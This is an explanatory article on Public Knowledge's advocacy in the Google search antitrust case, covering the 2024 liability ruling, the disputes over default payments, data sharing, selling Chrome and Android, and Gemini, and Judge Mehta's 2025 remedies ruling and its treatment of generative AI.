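# Public Knowledge on the Google search antitrust remedies and generative AI

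## The Google search case and Public Knowledge's part in it

*United States v. Google LLC* is an antitrust case about how people come to use Google's search engine. The US Justice Department and a group of states filed it in October 2020, and in August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The case then entered its remedies phase, in which the court decides what Google must do or stop doing. Public Knowledge, a consumer-advocacy group in Washington, had urged law enforcers to look into Google's search business before they sued. It sent staff to watch the trial and has since argued for strong remedies, focusing increasingly on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini.

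### The group and its funders

Public Knowledge works on technology policy. In 2008 the Ford Foundation gave it $600,000 to "defend citizens' rights in the emerging digital culture", and its work now includes competition and privacy. It takes part in the Google case as a non-party, through public statements and amicus briefs, which are written arguments that outsiders file with a court. Elise Phillips, its policy counsel and a former legislative counsel to Representative Pramila Jayapal, spoke publicly for the group when the ruling came. John Bergmayer has also acted as its counsel.

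Several companies with a stake in the outcome fund Public Knowledge. Its funding disclosure for 2024 lists Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI at $100,000 or more, the rival search engine DuckDuckGo at $50,000 or more, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, at $25,000 or more. Public Knowledge's *2023 Annual Giving From Major Supporters & Sponsors* (2025) lists DuckDuckGo in the top corporate band with Google and Microsoft, and does not name OpenAI as a donor. The bands give only minimums, so outsiders can't tell which company gave most. Google also names the group on its public-policy transparency list for 2025. Public Knowledge caps any one corporation's gifts at 10 percent of its annual budget and gets most of its revenue from charitable foundations.

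It is hard to infer a motive from these lists, because the donors include both Google and companies that want a court to restrain it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) lists Microsoft, OpenAI, DuckDuckGo and Mozilla alongside Public Knowledge among the outside filers. Mozilla gets most of its money from Google and has interests quite unlike those of the other three. With donors whose interests conflict, Public Knowledge could not easily adopt a position that suited them all. Still, Google's rivals outnumber it on the list, which is relevant when the group argues for giving those rivals access to Google's data.

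Public Knowledge's interest in the subject predates the OpenAI money. On May 18, 2020, Public Knowledge (2020) wrote to Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, about Google's conduct in digital advertising, and it sent the Justice Department a letter on the same subject. In late June it sent letters about search, enclosing a paper by Fiona Scott Morton, an economist at Yale, and David Dinielli of the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation that also funds Public Knowledge. Cole (2020) reported on the June letters in *Open Internet Group Pushes 'Roadmap' To Probe Google* for the legal news service Law360.

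Scott Morton and Dinielli offered enforcers two theories. One was that Google had signed exclusive contracts with phone makers and others to be their default search engine. The other was that Google had arranged its results page to bury specialised services such as Yelp and Expedia, which together could take substantial revenue from a general search engine. Four years later, Mehta based his ruling on the first. Public Knowledge's covering letter emphasised innovation. It argued that real competition would have forced Google to build a better search engine, and that the years of stagnation had done harm that was hard to measure.

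The group later observed that the government's suit "followed" its letters. The suit did come after the letters, but the Justice Department was already investigating Google when the group wrote them, and Public Knowledge's own advertising letter cited news that litigation was coming. The letters are therefore better evidence of the group's early position than of any influence on the decision to sue.

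### What the court found in August 2024

Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the 1890 statute on which American antitrust law is based, allows a company to have a monopoly. Since *United States v. Grinnell Corp.* (1966), courts have asked whether the company holds monopoly power in a definable market, and whether it gained or kept that power by shutting rivals out rather than through a better product, business skill or luck. A firm that lawfully wins nearly every customer on merit can still break the law if it then ties up the channels through which a rival would reach those customers.

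On August 5, 2024, after a nine-week trial without a jury, Mehta ruled against Google on both questions in a 277-page opinion. He found that Google had monopolies in two markets. "General search services" are engines that take questions on any subject, such as Google and Microsoft's Bing, but not Expedia. "General search text ads" are ads that look much like ordinary results and appear alongside them. The government had also alleged a monopoly over search advertising as a whole, but it lost on that claim.

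The illegal conduct was exclusive dealing, meaning agreements that keep a distributor from offering or promoting a rival's product. Distributors here are companies through whose devices or browsers people reach a search engine. The Congressional Research Service's *District Court Holds That Google Unlawfully Monopolizes Online Search* (2024) sorts them into browser developers, mobile device manufacturers and wireless carriers. Google gave Apple and Mozilla a share of its ad revenue for making it the default engine in Safari and Firefox. It had further leverage over Android phones because it owns the operating system. Manufacturers such as Samsung and Motorola needed a licence for Google's app store, which required them to preload Google Search. Separate revenue-sharing deals with manufacturers and carriers kept rival engines off the device.

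Public Knowledge's *U.S. v. Google*, an article from the months between the closing arguments and the ruling, put Google's payments to Apple at around $18 billion a year. Mehta's opinion put Google's total payments to all distributors in 2021 at more than $26 billion.

According to *Google Wants To Hit Pause on Search Remedies*, Public Knowledge's 2026 account of the findings, Google's share of general search queries was nearly 80 percent in 2009 and nearly 90 percent in 2020, while Bing, its largest rival, never passed 11 percent and has since dropped below 6. Google's market share is easy to confuse with the share of queries that the challenged agreements covered, which is much smaller. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, his later opinion on remedies, confirmed that share as "roughly 50%" of all search queries in the United States. A legal summary on JD Supra gives the same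 figure for search and nearly half for text ads.

About 40 percentage points of Google's 90 percent market share came from outside the contracts, including searches by people who had installed Google's Chrome browser on a Windows computer themselves. Google can cite those people as proof that users choose it without being prompted. The government responds that a rival locked out of half the market never collects the queries it would need to compete for the other half.

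### How defaults fed the monopoly

That answer depends on a feedback loop, which Mehta described in both opinions and which most of the later quarrels over remedies concern.

The loop starts with a default payment, which is money, usually a share of ad revenue, that Google pays a browser or device maker to make Google the preset search engine. This gets Google the search access points, the places where a user can enter a search, such as a browser's address bar or the search box on a phone's home screen. Most people keep the preset, so their queries go to Google. Many do not know what a default search engine is, and those who try to change it face a series of steps and confirmation screens that Mehta called "choice friction".

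Each query produces click-and-query data, a record of what the user searched for and which result they chose. Google uses these records throughout the search process, from deciding which web pages to collect to ranking them. This improves the results, which attracts more users. More queries also mean more ad auctions, and records of which ads people click help Google choose ads that earn more. Google uses that revenue to pay for the next round of defaults.

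A rival has fewer queries than Google, so it has less data, weaker results and less money to offer a distributor. Because default payments are a share of revenue, any rise in Google's ad prices also increases what the distributor receives and what a challenger would have to match. Public Knowledge wrote in its article before the ruling that Apple could sign with Bing, Yahoo or DuckDuckGo instead, but would earn a fraction of what Google pays.

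Mehta identified four harms to competition. The agreements closed off a substantial part of both markets, denied rivals the volume of queries they needed (called "scale" in the case), weakened the incentive to invest in search, and let Google raise the price of text ads with no competitor to stop it. The evidence on pricing included what Google staff called "pricing knobs", which raised prices by 5 to 15 percent at a time, in increments meant to pass for ordinary auction fluctuation. The evidence on investment included an experiment in 2020, in which Google degraded major parts of its ranking system for about three months. The court compared the loss in quality to taking away twice the information in Wikipedia, yet revenue fell by less than 1 percent. Google therefore had little commercial reason to improve search, although the experiment was short and users may be slow to notice a decline.

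The evidence that users would leave Google if given the chance is more mixed. Public Knowledge cites a study in which researchers paid people to use Bing for two weeks. Two-thirds of them did not stay with Bing afterwards, but a third did, which is strikingly high compared with Bing's share of under 6 percent. That result fits the expert testimony that people can only judge a search engine by using it.

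Google argued that the contracts explain little of its dominance. Before the period at issue, it already had 80 percent of queries, more scale than anyone else and the best technology. It also said the plaintiffs had not shown that a single browser developer, manufacturer or carrier wanted a different default. Mehta thought this went too far, because he had already held, in finding Google liable, that the agreements contributed significantly to maintaining its monopoly. He conceded that Google has the highest-quality search engine in the industry and that Microsoft hurt itself by missing the shift to mobile phones. Google did not create people's habit of sticking with defaults, but the contracts ensured that it got most of the benefit.

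### What a remedy has to do

How much the contracts are to blame matters because of the legal test for remedies. Mehta took the test from the 2001 Microsoft case, in which the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed the last antitrust suit of comparable size. A remedy has to free the market from the illegal conduct, deny the defendant the fruits of the violation, and leave in place no practices likely to produce a monopoly again. Older Supreme Court decisions add a general duty to restore competition.

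Everyone, Google included, agreed that the findings justified an order against exclusive search agreements. Denying Google the fruits of its violation is harder. Mehta identified those fruits as more than ten years without a serious challenger, tens of billions of dollars a year in revenue from default placements, and a store of user data that no rival could build. If the court only cancelled the contracts, Google would keep all of them, so the argument was over stronger measures, which can be behavioral or structural. A behavioral remedy orders or forbids certain conduct but leaves the company intact, while a structural remedy makes the company sell or separate part of itself.

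Mehta also required any remedy to reflect how strongly the evidence ties the illegal conduct to the survival of the monopoly. He had found the agreements to be a significant cause but not the only one, which weighed against the most drastic options, and in September 2025 he refused to order a sale of Chrome. As of October 21, 2026, the U.S. Department of Justice was defending both monopoly rulings against Google's appeal, and the appeals court had not yet scheduled oral argument.

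### Public Knowledge's first response

Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced that the company would appeal the 2024 ruling. He complained that Mehta had acknowledged the quality of Google's product but would not let the company make it "easily available", Courthouse News reported. John Schmidtlein, Google's trial lawyer, had called the default payments "the reflection of competition".

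Public Knowledge said the same day that it was "thrilled", in a statement attributed to Phillips. Like Mehta, she said that exclusive defaults kept rivals from growing and left Google with less reason to innovate, and that Google's hold on text ads led to higher prices and poorer ads. (She wrote of agreements "with Android", which is imprecise because Google owns Android and the contracts were with manufacturers and carriers.) She hoped for a level playing field and a "tipping point" against all the dominant platforms, but didn't ask for a particular remedy.

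Four days later, Phillips (2024) made more specific predictions in *Google Is Your Friend*, published in the online journal Tech Policy Press. She predicted that Mehta would bar Google from paying Apple for the default, stop it from forcing Google Search onto Android devices while keeping rivals off them, and forbid exclusive distribution deals for text ads. Mehta later allowed the payments to continue. Phillips saw such injunctions as only a short-term answer. She argued that they would stop Google from repeating what it had done, but that a company with close to 90 percent of the market would find other ways to cut off competition, so the judge should also consider a breakup, which could start with Android.

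This went further than the group had gone a few months before. In an article published between the closing arguments and the ruling, Public Knowledge had expected the court to issue injunctions modeled on the Microsoft settlement, and had looked to Congress for structural separation. Now Phillips wanted the judge to take up separation himself. She gave the idea one paragraph, and the reasoning in it is thin. A separately owned Android might well make it easier for people to switch search engines on their phones, but it would not affect the contract with Apple. The most expensive default of all would therefore still depend on the injunction that she thought insufficient in the long run.

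Phillips also wanted a body of technical experts to oversee Google's conduct, so that the company could not evade whatever the court ordered. She suggested that this body could be a new federal regulator for digital platforms, with power over other large technology companies as well, "as artificial intelligence and other technologies emerge". This was her only mention of AI, which was not unusual in August 2024. No witness at the liability trial had testified that generative AI was a near-term threat to search engines. When the remedies hearing opened in 2025, the first witness spoke almost entirely about generative AI.

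## What Public Knowledge asked the court to order, 2024 to May 2025

Public Knowledge set out its demands in three short documents, each more ambitious than the last. In *U.S. v. Google: What's Next?*, an article written before the ruling, Public Knowledge expected Mehta to act against Google's payments to Apple and its restrictions on Android manufacturers. The article did not mention data sharing or AI. The Justice Department and the states filed their first proposed judgment on November 20, 2024. The next day, Phillips endorsed it for Public Knowledge, including the sale of Chrome and a free licence to Google's click-and-query data.

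By May 2025, as the hearing on remedies was ending, Public Knowledge had its own one-page list of demands, *Remedies Framework in U.S. v. Google LLC (2020)*, which includes almost no argument. The government had meanwhile softened its position. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs' Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), filed in March, the plaintiffs no longer asked Google to sell its stakes in AI companies, only to give notice of new ones. They also relaxed their terms for ad syndication, in which Google supplies ads that another company shows in its own product. They had previously wanted Google to supply these ads at marginal cost, the cost of serving one more query, with nothing towards the cost of building the system.

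| Demand | Public Knowledge, May 2025 | U.S. Department of Justice, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | Sale | Sale |
| Android | Complete sale | Sale only if other remedies fail or Google evades them |
| Defaults | Ban on default-setting agreements | Ban on payments for defaults and placement |
| Click-and-query data | Non-discriminatory access, no price given | Free for ten years |
| Ad syndication | Marginal cost for ten years | Non-discriminatory terms, marginal cost only if other remedies fail |
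| Publishers' AI opt-out | Absent | Included |
| Gemini | Absent | Included |

Public Knowledge therefore asked for more than the government did on Android and ad syndication, and for less on AI. It seems to have made its case only in public, as no filing by the group during the 2025 hearing is known. Its *US v. Google Amicus Curiae Brief*, which opposed Google's request for a partial stay, dates from 2026. Other outsiders did file in 2025, including the American Economic Liberties Project, which announced in *Economic Liberties Files Amicus Brief In Google Search Remedies Case* (2025) a May 9 brief urging Mehta not to weaken the remedy.

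### Default payments

In its article, Public Knowledge treated the payment ban as a way to give Apple a real decision. Apple could show users a choice screen, build its own search engine, sign with a rival, or leave users to type in a search engine themselves. The group thought the last option was the least likely.

Google offered to give up exclusivity but wanted to keep paying. In its *Defendant's Proposed Conclusions of Law* (2025), Google proposed a judgment of at most three years that would let browser companies reconsider their default annually. It had already signed new agreements with Samsung, Motorola, Verizon and AT&T that priced each search access point separately. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Post-Trial Brief* (2025), the plaintiffs replied that Google would win nearly all of these deals anyway, because it earns more from each search than its rivals.

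Google can outbid a rival for default placement even without an exclusivity clause, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the users of one phone model make 100 million searches a year, and Google would earn 5 cents on each while a rival would earn 3. The default is then worth $5 million to Google and $3 million to the rival. Even if the rival offered all of its revenue, Google could beat it by offering 61 percent of its own, or $3.05 million, and keep almost $2 million. If users changed the setting and a fifth of the searches went back to Google, the rival could offer no more than $2.4 million. Under a payment ban, Google could offer nothing and the rival could win with a modest bid, but the phone maker may then receive much less than $3.05 million.

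Testimony at the hearing fits this arithmetic. Kevin Murphy, Google's own economic expert, conceded that Google would probably outbid its rivals, certainly at first and likely for longer. Nick Turley of OpenAI said Android manufacturers had told his company that it would need to offer "significantly more money". Tasneem Chipty, the government's economist, estimated that a ban could move about 31 percent of US queries away from Google. She assumed that distributors would give the defaults to rivals, but a distributor could keep Google as the default without being paid.

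Google's best objection was that the remedy did not fit the violation. The plaintiffs had attacked exclusive contracts and told the court they were not challenging search defaults as such. Chipty agreed that Google could have paid for distribution in a competitive market. Google also pointed out that the judge who set the remedies in the Microsoft case in 2002 had called a complete ban on paying manufacturers to support Microsoft's products "absurd". The government answered that Google's higher earnings per search came partly from the illegal contracts, so letting Google bid with those earnings would prolong the violation. That is plausible, but nobody could say how much of the advantage came from the contracts.

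Mozilla (2025) objected on behalf of the companies that receive the money. It told the court that the ban would remove about 85 percent of its annual US revenue, which its chief financial officer, Eric Muhlheim, called an "existential threat". Mozilla also maintains Gecko, a browser engine, which is the software that turns a web page's code into what appears on the screen. Apple and Google own the other two engines, so Mozilla argued that a remedy for search could leave them with more control over how the web works.

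Mozilla made Yahoo the US default in Firefox in 2014, partly to encourage competition. Users complained, many switched to another engine, and some eventually left Firefox. Mozilla returned to Google in 2017. It also spent five months projecting its revenue with Bing as the default, and expected Microsoft to pay less without Google bidding against it.

Mozilla asked for an exemption for independent browsers, meaning those whose developers do not also make an operating system or phones. By the plaintiffs' figures, these browsers account for 2.3 percent of Google's US search traffic, and Chipty calculated that applying the payment ban to them would shift only 0.6 percent of the market. These figures strongly support the exemption but are weak evidence against banning payments to Apple. The government replied to distributors in general that their income would recover as competition grew, but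 that would do little for a company that might fail first. Public Knowledge's proposed ban covered browsers, with no exemption for independent ones, even though Mozilla is one of its donors.

### Click-and-query data

In November 2024 Public Knowledge called a no-cost licence to click-and-query data "critical to balancing the scales of power in online search". Phillips did not explain how rivals would use the data, but the government did, in some detail. It wanted Google to share the records behind two of its ranking systems. Glue counts how users interacted with everything on a results page over 13 months. RankEmbed is a machine-learning system, trained partly on user data, that predicts how relevant a page is to a query. A rival would get the records but would have to build its own ranking system from them. The data should help most with unusual queries, which a small engine may never have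 seen.

The government also asked for information about Google's search index, its stored catalogue of web pages. This included which pages are duplicates, how often Google revisits each page, whether a page suits phones, and scores for quality, spam and popularity. A rival could use this information to decide which pages to collect first. In its framework, Public Knowledge asked for access to the index and to "ranking signals" without saying which parts, so it is hard to tell whether the group wanted more than the government did.

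Turley testified that even with all of Google's data, OpenAI would need at least five years just to learn whether it could answer every query from its own index. The government therefore also wanted Google to syndicate search results, so that rivals could show good answers while they built their own systems.

Google objected that this would reward free riders. It argued that rivals would receive the results of 25 years of investment, could copy its product, and would have less reason to build anything themselves. Google would also have less reason to improve what it had to hand over, it said. CCIA (2025), a technology trade association that receives money from Google, told the court that several of the proposed remedies would hamper innovation.

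The plaintiffs proposed several limits to prevent free riding. Only a "qualified competitor", a rival approved based on its plan to invest in search, could take part. Its share of syndicated queries would shrink over time, and the data would arrive periodically, so a copier would always be behind. In March the government had proposed to make the user data free, but by the end of the hearing it said Google would recover its marginal costs. Both sides claimed support from James Allan, Google's expert on search technology. Google cited his view that rivals could reverse-engineer its systems, and the government quoted his remark that "Glue itself is not being revealed". The free-rider objection is more convincing against syndication, which provides a finished results page, than against click records, which are useless without further work.

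### What happened when researchers paid people to use Bing

Another doubt is whether data sharing would change what people use. The best evidence comes from the experiment with paid Bing users that Public Knowledge later cited. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited American desktop users through an online survey panel in March and April 2024. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches until two months after the first survey. The final sample had 1,461 people. Allcott and colleagues released a first version of the paper in January 2025, three months before the remedies hearing.

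They assigned Google users at random to several groups:

- **Active choice.** Participants had to say which engine they wanted as their default, and received help in setting it. Only 1.2 percent moved to Bing.
- **Two weeks of Bing.** Researchers offered payment for using Bing for 14 days and then asked participants to choose again. At $10, 58 percent switched, and 33 percent of those stayed with Bing once the payment ended.
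- **Two days of Bing.** Participants received $10 to change their default for two days, with no reminder to change it back. Of the 81 percent who accepted, 60 percent were still using Bing after two weeks and 46 percent after two months.

The 33 percent figure excludes people who refused the money. Of everyone offered $10, about a fifth ended up choosing Bing, still many times the share who chose it without having tried it. Most of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected. In the two-day group, 38 percent of the people who kept Bing said they preferred it, while 42 percent had forgotten to switch back or hadn't bothered.

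These results support Public Knowledge's belief in the power of defaults, but Google's default in Chrome works mainly by keeping people from finding out what Bing is like. In a model of the desktop market that Allcott and colleagues built from their findings, making Bing the default on every browser raised its share by 39 percentage points. It also left consumers worse off by $73 each per year, because many would be stuck with an engine they liked less. Showing a choice screen when Chrome is first installed added only 1.3 points, so little would probably change if Apple responded to a payment ban with a choice screen, the option Public Knowledge had put first for Apple. The most promising design in the model was to start everyone on Bing and show the choice screen later, which cut Google's share by 15 points while leaving consumers almost no worse off.

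In the model, sharing Google's click-and-query data with Bing barely changed market shares. Using Bing's internal logs, the researchers estimated that the data would raise the rate at which Bing users click on a result from 23.5 to 24.8 percent. Users also did not seem very sensitive to quality. When the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, Bing's share fell by an estimated 3.4 points, which was too little to distinguish from chance, although the true effect could be as large as 9 points.

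That weakens the case for click data as a remedy on its own, but the researchers call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. It also concerns Bing, which already has a lot of data. They found that each additional query adds less than the one before, so a new engine starting with almost no data should gain more. The experiment did not cover phones or access to Google's index. Microsoft supplied the logs, three of the researchers had worked at its research arm, and another has been a litigation consultant for Google.

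### Selling Chrome and Android

A payment ban would not affect Chrome, because Google owns the browser and pays nobody to be its default search engine. People who installed Chrome themselves account for about 20 percent of all US searches, and Google is the search engine on 92 percent of Chrome browsers on Windows. Phillips argued in November 2024 that a sale of Chrome would stop Google from using the browser to push people towards its other services. The U.S. Department of Justice estimated that opening Chrome's default to competition would move at least 7 percent of the market away from Google. Executives from OpenAI, Perplexity (which makes an AI search engine) and Yahoo said they would be interested in buying Chrome.

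Google replied that the plaintiffs had never challenged its right to choose the default search engine in its own browser, and that separating Chrome would be technically complex and destroy much of its value. The plaintiffs' experts disputed the technical objection. The legal objection was harder to answer, and the government had to argue that Chrome, though lawful in itself, made the illegal contracts more effective.

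By May 2025, Public Knowledge had moved well away from the government's position on Android. The government's November 2024 proposal let Google choose between selling Android immediately and following rules against using it to favour its own search engine, with a possible court-ordered sale later if the rules failed. Phillips supported this proposal, saying that unbundling or divestiture would give "other app stores or services" a fairer chance. In March 2025 the government dropped the immediate sale option and kept only the contingent sale. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*, that sale would require a showing, five years after judgment, that the first remedies had not restored competition. In May, Public Knowledge asked Mehta for an order to "completely divest Android OS", without attaching conditions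 or explaining why.

The demand that Google sell Android is the weakest of the group's demands. App stores were not one of the markets Google had monopolized, and Mehta had ruled for Google on the plaintiffs' challenge to how it designed its Android apps. Google said even a contingent sale was technically unworkable and would do tremendous harm. The government could at least present its contingent version as a threat that would encourage Google to comply. Public Knowledge also wanted to bar Google from tying search to the Play Store, its Android app store, which suggests the group expected Google to keep the store after selling the operating system. If so, Google would keep some of its leverage over phone makers, and the tying ban would matter more than the sale.

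### Publishers and Gemini

Michigan Public reported in *Why Google's search engine trial is about AI* (2025) that AI had become the focus of the remedies hearing by its second week. Public Knowledge made one specific demand about AI, in November 2024, when it endorsed giving publishers the right to keep their content from being used to train Google's AI products.

Google already offered publishers a control called Google-Extended, but in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Remedies Proposed Findings of Fact* (2025), the plaintiffs said that it covered only models trained by DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A publisher that wanted to keep its content out of training for the AI in Google Search had to give up all its traffic from Google, which few can do without. Google answered that none of this was related to the contracts Mehta had found illegal, and that the plaintiffs had called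 no witnesses on it.

Publishers were worried about grounding as well as training. In grounding, an AI search engine looks up pages when someone asks a question and bases its answer on them. News/Media Alliance (2025), a publishers' group, asked the court for a right to refuse this use while remaining in ordinary search results. The government's November proposal had included this right, the March version left it out, and after the hearing the government supported restoring it. Public Knowledge's endorsement mentioned only training, and its May framework left the subject out.

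The larger dispute was over Gemini. The government wanted to treat the Gemini app as a search access point, so that Google could not pay for its placement either. Users could already run a Google search and see the results page inside the app, and Nick Fox, the head of Google Search, accepted that this would make it an access point. Verizon and AT&T had both tried to have Gemini included in their revenue-sharing deals. Google was also paying Samsung for phones that met conditions on Gemini's installation, placement, default status and usage. Chipty testified that Google could use the app to get around a ban on search defaults (Vasant, 2025, *Google could leverage Gemini to dodge ban on default search*, for the news service MLex).

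Google replied that chatbots were not part of the market it had been found to monopolize. The plaintiffs had argued at the first trial that generative AI was not a reasonable substitute for a search engine, and they still accepted that it was not general search. Google was also not dominant in chatbots. ChatGPT had an estimated 160 million daily users and had won a place on the iPhone ahead of Gemini, and Perplexity had a deal to come preinstalled on Android phones. Google compared the proposal to one in the Microsoft case, where the judge did not accept that a possible future threat to Windows was enough reason to extend the remedies to handheld devices.

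Google's point about the market is a good reason to hesitate before giving its data to AI companies. It is a weaker defense of the Gemini deals, because the government was concerned that the app would lead people back to Google Search, which could happen even if chatbots never compete with search engines.

None of Public Knowledge's three documents mentioned Gemini. The group indirectly supported restricting it by endorsing the November proposal, which would have barred Google from using AI products such as Gemini to favour its own search engine. The American Economic Liberties Project's *US v. Google Remedies Day 1* (2025) was much more direct, calling a remedy critical to competition in "both search and generative AI". Public Knowledge's May framework would have banned default deals that give Google "preferential treatment in search". Whether that ban covered paying Samsung to install Gemini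 depended on the question the two sides had just spent three weeks arguing about.

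## Judge Mehta's ruling and Public Knowledge's response, September to December 2025

On September 2, 2025, Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or Android or stop paying for default placement. He banned exclusive deals, ordered Google to share some of its search data, and included AI products and AI companies in the remedy. He explained the ruling in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), where he described looking into the future as "[n]ot exactly a judge's forte".

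Public Knowledge's demands in the table come from its May framework, the list it published after the ruling and, for publishers, its endorsement of the government's proposal in November 2024.

| Subject | Public Knowledge wanted | Mehta ordered | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default payments | Complete ban on default agreements | Payments allowed, without exclusivity and for one year at a time | A ban could hurt distributors and consumers |
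| Chrome | Sale | No sale | Weak proof that illegal conduct explains Google's dominance |
| Android | Unconditional sale | No sale, immediate or contingent | No evidence that a sale was feasible or would help |
| Click-and-query data | Non-discriminatory, real-time access | Two datasets, at least twice | Google gained the data partly through illegal contracts |
| Search index | Access, including ranking signals | One snapshot of basic page data | Gives rivals a start without exposing Google's engineering |
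| Syndication | Fair terms, with ads at marginal cost for ten years | Five years on ordinary commercial terms | Very cheap supply would discourage rivals from building their own systems |
| Choice screens | Not on its September list | None | Little effect in Europe, and courts should not design products |
| Publishers' AI opt-out | Right to refuse AI training | None | Unrelated to the illegal contracts |

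### Default payments

Mehta accepted much of the argument for a payment ban. He thought a ban could bring "a much-needed thaw", because distributors would have to look to other search engines for revenue and Apple might build its own. But he worried that distributors would have to choose between keeping Google as the default and earning nothing, or picking a weaker engine and earning less than they do now.

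If browser developers and phone makers kept Google under a payment ban, Google would have the same traffic at a fraction of the cost. It had paid Apple alone an estimated $20 billion worldwide in 2022. Mehta feared that if they switched, small browsers might fail and phone makers might raise prices or remove features. Much of the evidence for these harms came from companies that receive the payments, including Samsung, Motorola, Apple and Mozilla, which have an interest in keeping them. But Chipty, the government's own economist, agreed that payments could well fall in the first years. She expected consumers to gain eventually but couldn't say when. Mehta also found that her estimate of how many queries a ban would move was too speculative.

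Mehta also relied on the study by Allcott and colleagues, whose model showed a large loss to consumers if every desktop browser defaulted to Bing. This support is weaker than he suggested, because a payment ban would not change the default in Chrome. He also used the study inconsistently. He discounted its finding that data sharing would barely change market shares, saying it covered only desktop searches, but the finding he relied on has the same limitation.

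Mehta's ruling lets Google keep paying for placement of its products, under conditions. Google can't require phone makers to take Search, Chrome or Gemini to get a Play Store licence. It also can't make payment for one of these products depend on the placement of another, or on keeping a product in place for more than a year. Google had offered browser companies an annual chance to change their default, and Mehta extended the one-year limit to phone makers and carriers because long contracts had also kept rivals out.

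Mehta conceded that distributors would still have reason to stay with Google. He said he would reconsider a ban, or a milder remedy, if the other remedies do not substantially restore competition.

### Chrome and Android

Mehta did not order Google to sell Chrome, although he called the case for a sale "straightforward", given how many searches Chrome's default setting brings Google. Under the Microsoft precedent, a structural remedy requires clearer evidence that the illegal conduct caused the monopoly to last. After two trials, he could not separate the effect of the contracts from that of Google's better product, investment and brand well enough to justify a sale.

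Selling Chrome also raised practical objections. More than 80 percent of its monthly users live outside the United States, while the case concerned only American markets. Chrome also relies on Google's systems to sign users in, store their data and protect them from dangerous sites. Mehta doubted that a buyer could replace these systems without making the browser worse. But he rejected one of Google's legal objections, holding that a court can sometimes order the sale of an asset even if owning it was lawful.

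Judge Mehta spent less than two pages on the Android proposal. The plaintiffs had presented no evidence that a sale was feasible or of how it would affect the market, and Chipty herself agreed that even a contingent sale "seemed to go too far". Public Knowledge had wanted an unconditional sale, which would have required even more evidence.

### Data for rivals

Several witnesses described an "80–20 problem" in building a search index. A new company can learn to answer about 80 percent of queries fairly soon, but the rest are rare questions whose answers may be on obscure pages that it does not know exist. Mehta therefore ordered Google to give each qualified competitor one snapshot of information about the pages in its index:

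- an identifier for each page, with duplicates marked
- the web address that goes with each identifier
- when Google first found the page and when it last visited
- a spam score
- a marker for the type of device the page suits

Google will supply the snapshot at marginal cost. It once shared comparable data with Yahoo Japan under a commercial agreement. The snapshot does not include the pages themselves, so a rival still has to visit and process them. Mehta left out Google's quality and popularity scores. The quality score comes mostly from Google's own engineering, and the plaintiffs had not shown how far the popularity score depends on user data.

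Mehta was more generous with click-and-query data, which he regarded as the core of Google's advantage. The 13 months of user data that Google trains on equal more than 17 years of Bing's. Rivals will receive at least two deliveries of the records behind Glue and RankEmbed, the two ranking systems the government had singled out. Mehta planned to cap the number of deliveries after consulting the technical committee, the expert body that will help oversee the remedies.

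How useful these records will be depends on how Google anonymizes them. A search about a rare illness from a small town could identify someone even without a name. Experts for both sides agreed that Google could share some data safely, but the techniques that protect users also remove useful records. When Google shared search data under a European law, its privacy filters excluded 99 percent of queries. A similar result in the United States would make this remedy nearly useless, especially for the rare queries that rivals need most.

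Mehta refused to make Google share its ads data, for several reasons. The request covered records that advertisers give Google in confidence, such as whether a customer went on to buy something. The plaintiffs asked for data behind "AdBrain models" but offered no specific testimony about what those were. He also doubted that the data would help competition. Advertisers already split their spending between Google and Bing about 90 to 10, nearly the same as the two engines' shares of search, which suggests that advertisers spend according to where users search.

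### Syndication, choice screens and publishers

Mehta limited the syndication of search results to five years. A rival may use Google for no more than 40 percent of its queries in the first year, and the limit falls after that. Google must offer terms no worse than those its other customers get, but it does not have to supply results at marginal cost.

On price, Mehta relied on a brief from Brave, a small American company that has a browser and its own search index. Brave argued that supplying results at marginal cost would attract companies that just put a new name on Google's results, and would undercut Brave and Microsoft, which sell search results themselves. Mehta applied similar reasoning to ads, where Microsoft is the only other supplier of search text ads. This reasoning is a serious problem for Public Knowledge's demand for ten years of ads at marginal cost, which might have strengthened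 Google's position in one of the two markets it had monopolized.

Mehta rejected choice screens partly because he thought courts should avoid redesigning products. He also had evidence from Europe, where Android phones have had to show them since 2020. One study found that they reduced Google's market share there by only 0.5 to 1.5 percent. He rejected the publishers' opt-out because he saw it as regulation unrelated to Google's illegal contracts.

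### How generative AI affected the ruling

Generative AI made Mehta more lenient about payments. At the time of the first trial, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described search as the "biggest no fly zone" for investors. By 2025, investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI products that might draw people away from search engines. Mehta hoped that these companies could compete for distribution if they built something better. He was also reluctant to handicap Google in a market where it was behind. OpenAI estimated ChatGPT's US share at about 85 percent in December 2024, compared with 7 percent for Gemini.

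Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, testified that Google searches in Safari had fallen for the first time in 22 years, probably because of chatbots. Other evidence suggested that AI was not weakening Google's position. Microsoft had added AI to Bing without gaining market share. Neeva, a search engine built on AI, had closed because it could not get enough distribution. Google's AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers on the results page, had increased its US searches by 1.5 to 2 percent.

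Mehta concluded that AI had "not yet fundamentally altered market dynamics", so his leniency on payments rested on a forecast about AI's effect on the market. It also left AI companies bidding for placement against Google, which could draw on its search revenue. The ban was meant to solve that problem.

Mehta also treated AI as a reason to widen the remedy. Google had objected that chatbots were outside the markets it had monopolized. In response, Mehta cited the 2002 Microsoft decision, in which the judge extended the remedy to server software because it could work much like the products Microsoft had suppressed and might weaken the monopoly. Mehta thought the same reasoning applied to chatbots because they, like search engines, answer questions on almost any subject.

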